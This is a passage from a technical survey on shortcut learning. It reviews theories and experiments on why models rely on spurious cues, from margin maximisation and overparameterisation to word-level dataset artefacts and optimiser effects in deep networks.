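A model can also get the counterexamples right by memorising them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost exactly the worked example, but added 298 random noise values to each input. The cue was right 90% of the time and was ten times as large as the intended feature, which was always right. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the cue was right only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy was below 40% and stayed below 50% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

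The noise changes the outcome because each example's noise is nearly unique. A model can add a little weight in the direction of one counterexample's noise, which raises that example's margin a lot and affects the others only slightly. It can then use the cue for the 90% of examples where the cue works and memorise the rest. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the intended feature if there are few enough counterexamples, enough noise dimensions and a large enough cue. They blame the preference for large margins, because a linear model with fewer weights than training examples would have to use only the intended feature if it gave every example the same margin.

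To test this explanation, Puli and colleagues trained networks with losses that discourage very large margins. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. These figures are averages of only two runs. One of the losses is *Gradient Starvation*'s penalty on large outputs, and the two papers give conflicting explanations of why it works. Puli and colleagues show that it also helps in their linear example, where a key assumption of the starvation proof fails. They attribute the benefit to more even margins.

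Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, connect memorisation with model size. They trained networks of different widths to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people were men. The loss gave the rare groups extra weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test pictures in its worst group. Wide networks fitted the training set perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%.

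Their theory assumes that the intended feature is noisy and that training favours small weights, which discourages memorising. Suppose the cue fails on 50 of 1,000 examples, while the intended feature is too noisy to classify 200 of them. A model then has to memorise 50 examples if it follows the cue and 200 if it follows the intended feature, so a large model relies on the cue. A model too small to memorise the examples where the cue fails gets a lower loss by using the intended feature, because those examples carry extra weight in the loss.

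This also explains why giving rare examples extra weight did not help the large networks. The extra weight changes how much each example counts in the loss, but not the maximum-margin solution. Discarding examples from the common groups does change that solution, because a network that follows the intended feature then has less to memorise. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the celebrity photographs had a worst-group error of only 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%.

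Puli and colleagues object that when the intended feature is noisy, even the best possible predictor uses the cue, so this theory cannot explain shortcuts where the intended feature is perfect. They also stress that their linear model had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so shortcut learning doesn't require more parameters than examples. Comparing model size with the number of counterexamples makes the results easier to reconcile. The linear experiment had only about 100 counterexamples, and the 298 noise dimensions were more than enough for the model to memorise them.

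Sagawa and colleagues discarded mostly examples that agreed with the cue, which made the cue less reliable. The benefit of doing so is therefore compatible with the finding of Marty and colleagues that more data can move a network from a simple cue to a better feature. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression and compare rules by the total number of bits needed to describe each rule and correct its errors. A cue that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits per example to correct. If the intended rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes smaller than the cue's after about 2,100 examples.

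### Single words and their combinations

These theories take for granted that someone has separated the cue from the intended feature. For language, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a general criterion. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a reader has to combine it with its context. For two labels and any word $x_i$, the criterion is

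$$p(y \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Gardner and colleagues call any departure from this an artefact, and show how a small bias in collecting data produces one. Suppose "amazing" is equally common with both labels, but a writer who thinks of a negative example containing it discards the example with probability *r* and tries again. Positive examples then make up 1/(2 − *r*) of those containing the word, or two thirds if *r* is one half. Visual priming has a similar effect in VQA when people choose which objects to ask about.

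Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not remove it. If a word occurs with the positive label 52% of the time, the deviation from 50% is 0.4 standard errors with 100 occurrences and 4 standard errors with 10,000. In SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, Gardner and colleagues found significant deviations for many words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "there". They then gave a trained model one word at a time. On average, the model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with that label than for those least associated with it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the words in context.

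Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that correlations between words and labels are not all equally robust. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might be correlated with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail if the reviewers dislike pizza, which is a plausible change. "Amazing" would mislead the model in the same way only if the word changed its meaning or negation became more common.

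Eisenstein also shows how hard it is to meet the criterion. Suppose 80% of both positive and negative reviews avoid negation. Positive adjectives then occur in 80% of the positive reviews ("was delicious") and 20% of the negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). The adjective is informative even though nobody collected the data in a biased way. It would stop being informative only if half of all reviews used negation. Even then, changing the adjective would change the label, so a word can satisfy the criterion and still affect the answer.

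The two papers agree that a model needs to combine words but disagree about whether every correlation between a word and a label is a fault. Eisenstein's distinction identifies the correlations most likely to fail on new data, but applying it requires knowing which words should affect the label. It also does not settle every case in the three benchmarks. In the Story Cloze Test, "hated" is more common in wrong endings, and changing it to "loved" may well make a wrong ending right. The word is relevant, yet a model that rejects an ending because it contains "hated", without reading the story, is taking a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features, on which the label really depends, are common in language tasks and that neither criterion suits them.

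Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that balancing single words is not enough. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

If a sentiment dataset has four two-word phrases and each word occurs once with each label, a model can still memorise the phrases. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the phrases as well would mean giving each one both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. VQA v2, another balanced dataset, has a similar limitation, since rules that combine words with objects in the picture still predict many of its answers.

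Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable, because people rely on default assumptions when the context is incomplete. A model should know that people are usually happy to receive a gift, even though a story may describe someone who is not. This is a fair objection to removing such knowledge from training data, but a weaker one to balanced test sets, which must include exceptions to show whether a model uses the context.

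### Results for deep networks

Most of these theorems concern linear models, or networks that behave almost linearly. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the margin result to deep networks in which multiplying all parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Many fully connected and convolutional networks meet this condition. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin keeps increasing. But training is only guaranteed to approach a point that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum, and the margin there may not be the largest possible. The result also does not determine which features the network uses to obtain its margin.

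*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a nonlinear network that has to combine features. The label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither of these inputs is informative alone, as Gardner and colleagues would require. A third input is a cue that usually equals the label, and the rest are noise. Both layers of the network train by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with new examples at every step.

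In a very short first stage of training, the signs of the network's weights line up so that the cue's weight can grow. That weight then grows exponentially, and the cue soon determines nearly all predictions. In the longest stage, the cue's weight grows more slowly, but the examples it predicts correctly no longer produce enough gradient for the network to learn the combination. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong, even after enough training to learn the combination if there were no cue. This is much like gradient starvation, but in a network whose features change during training.

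The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, there are only simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron. In simulations with enough counterexamples, some neurons eventually learned the combination while others kept the cue. In the idealised calculation, the intended feature grows at a rate of

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

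where λ is the share of counterexamples. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% makes the growth about 4.3 times slower. A few counterexamples may therefore be enough for a network to learn the intended rule in principle, but not within the time that researchers train it.

How soon a network learns the intended feature also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* contrasts gradient descent with Muon and supports the contrast with theory for deep networks without nonlinear units, where only gradient descent learns the strongest component of the data sooner than the others. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a related difference in a three-layer network trained on data with a simple cue and a more complex intended feature. Stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the cue, while Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts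 the step size for each parameter, used more of the intended feature and scored higher on the test.

Puli and colleagues found that, even with one optimiser, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate, which sets the step size, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. They suggest that high values of both make training too unstable for margins to grow. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) offers a different explanation for the benefit of large steps. When a network makes very confident predictions from the cue, the examples it gets right have almost no gradient, so the counterexamples dominate the next update.
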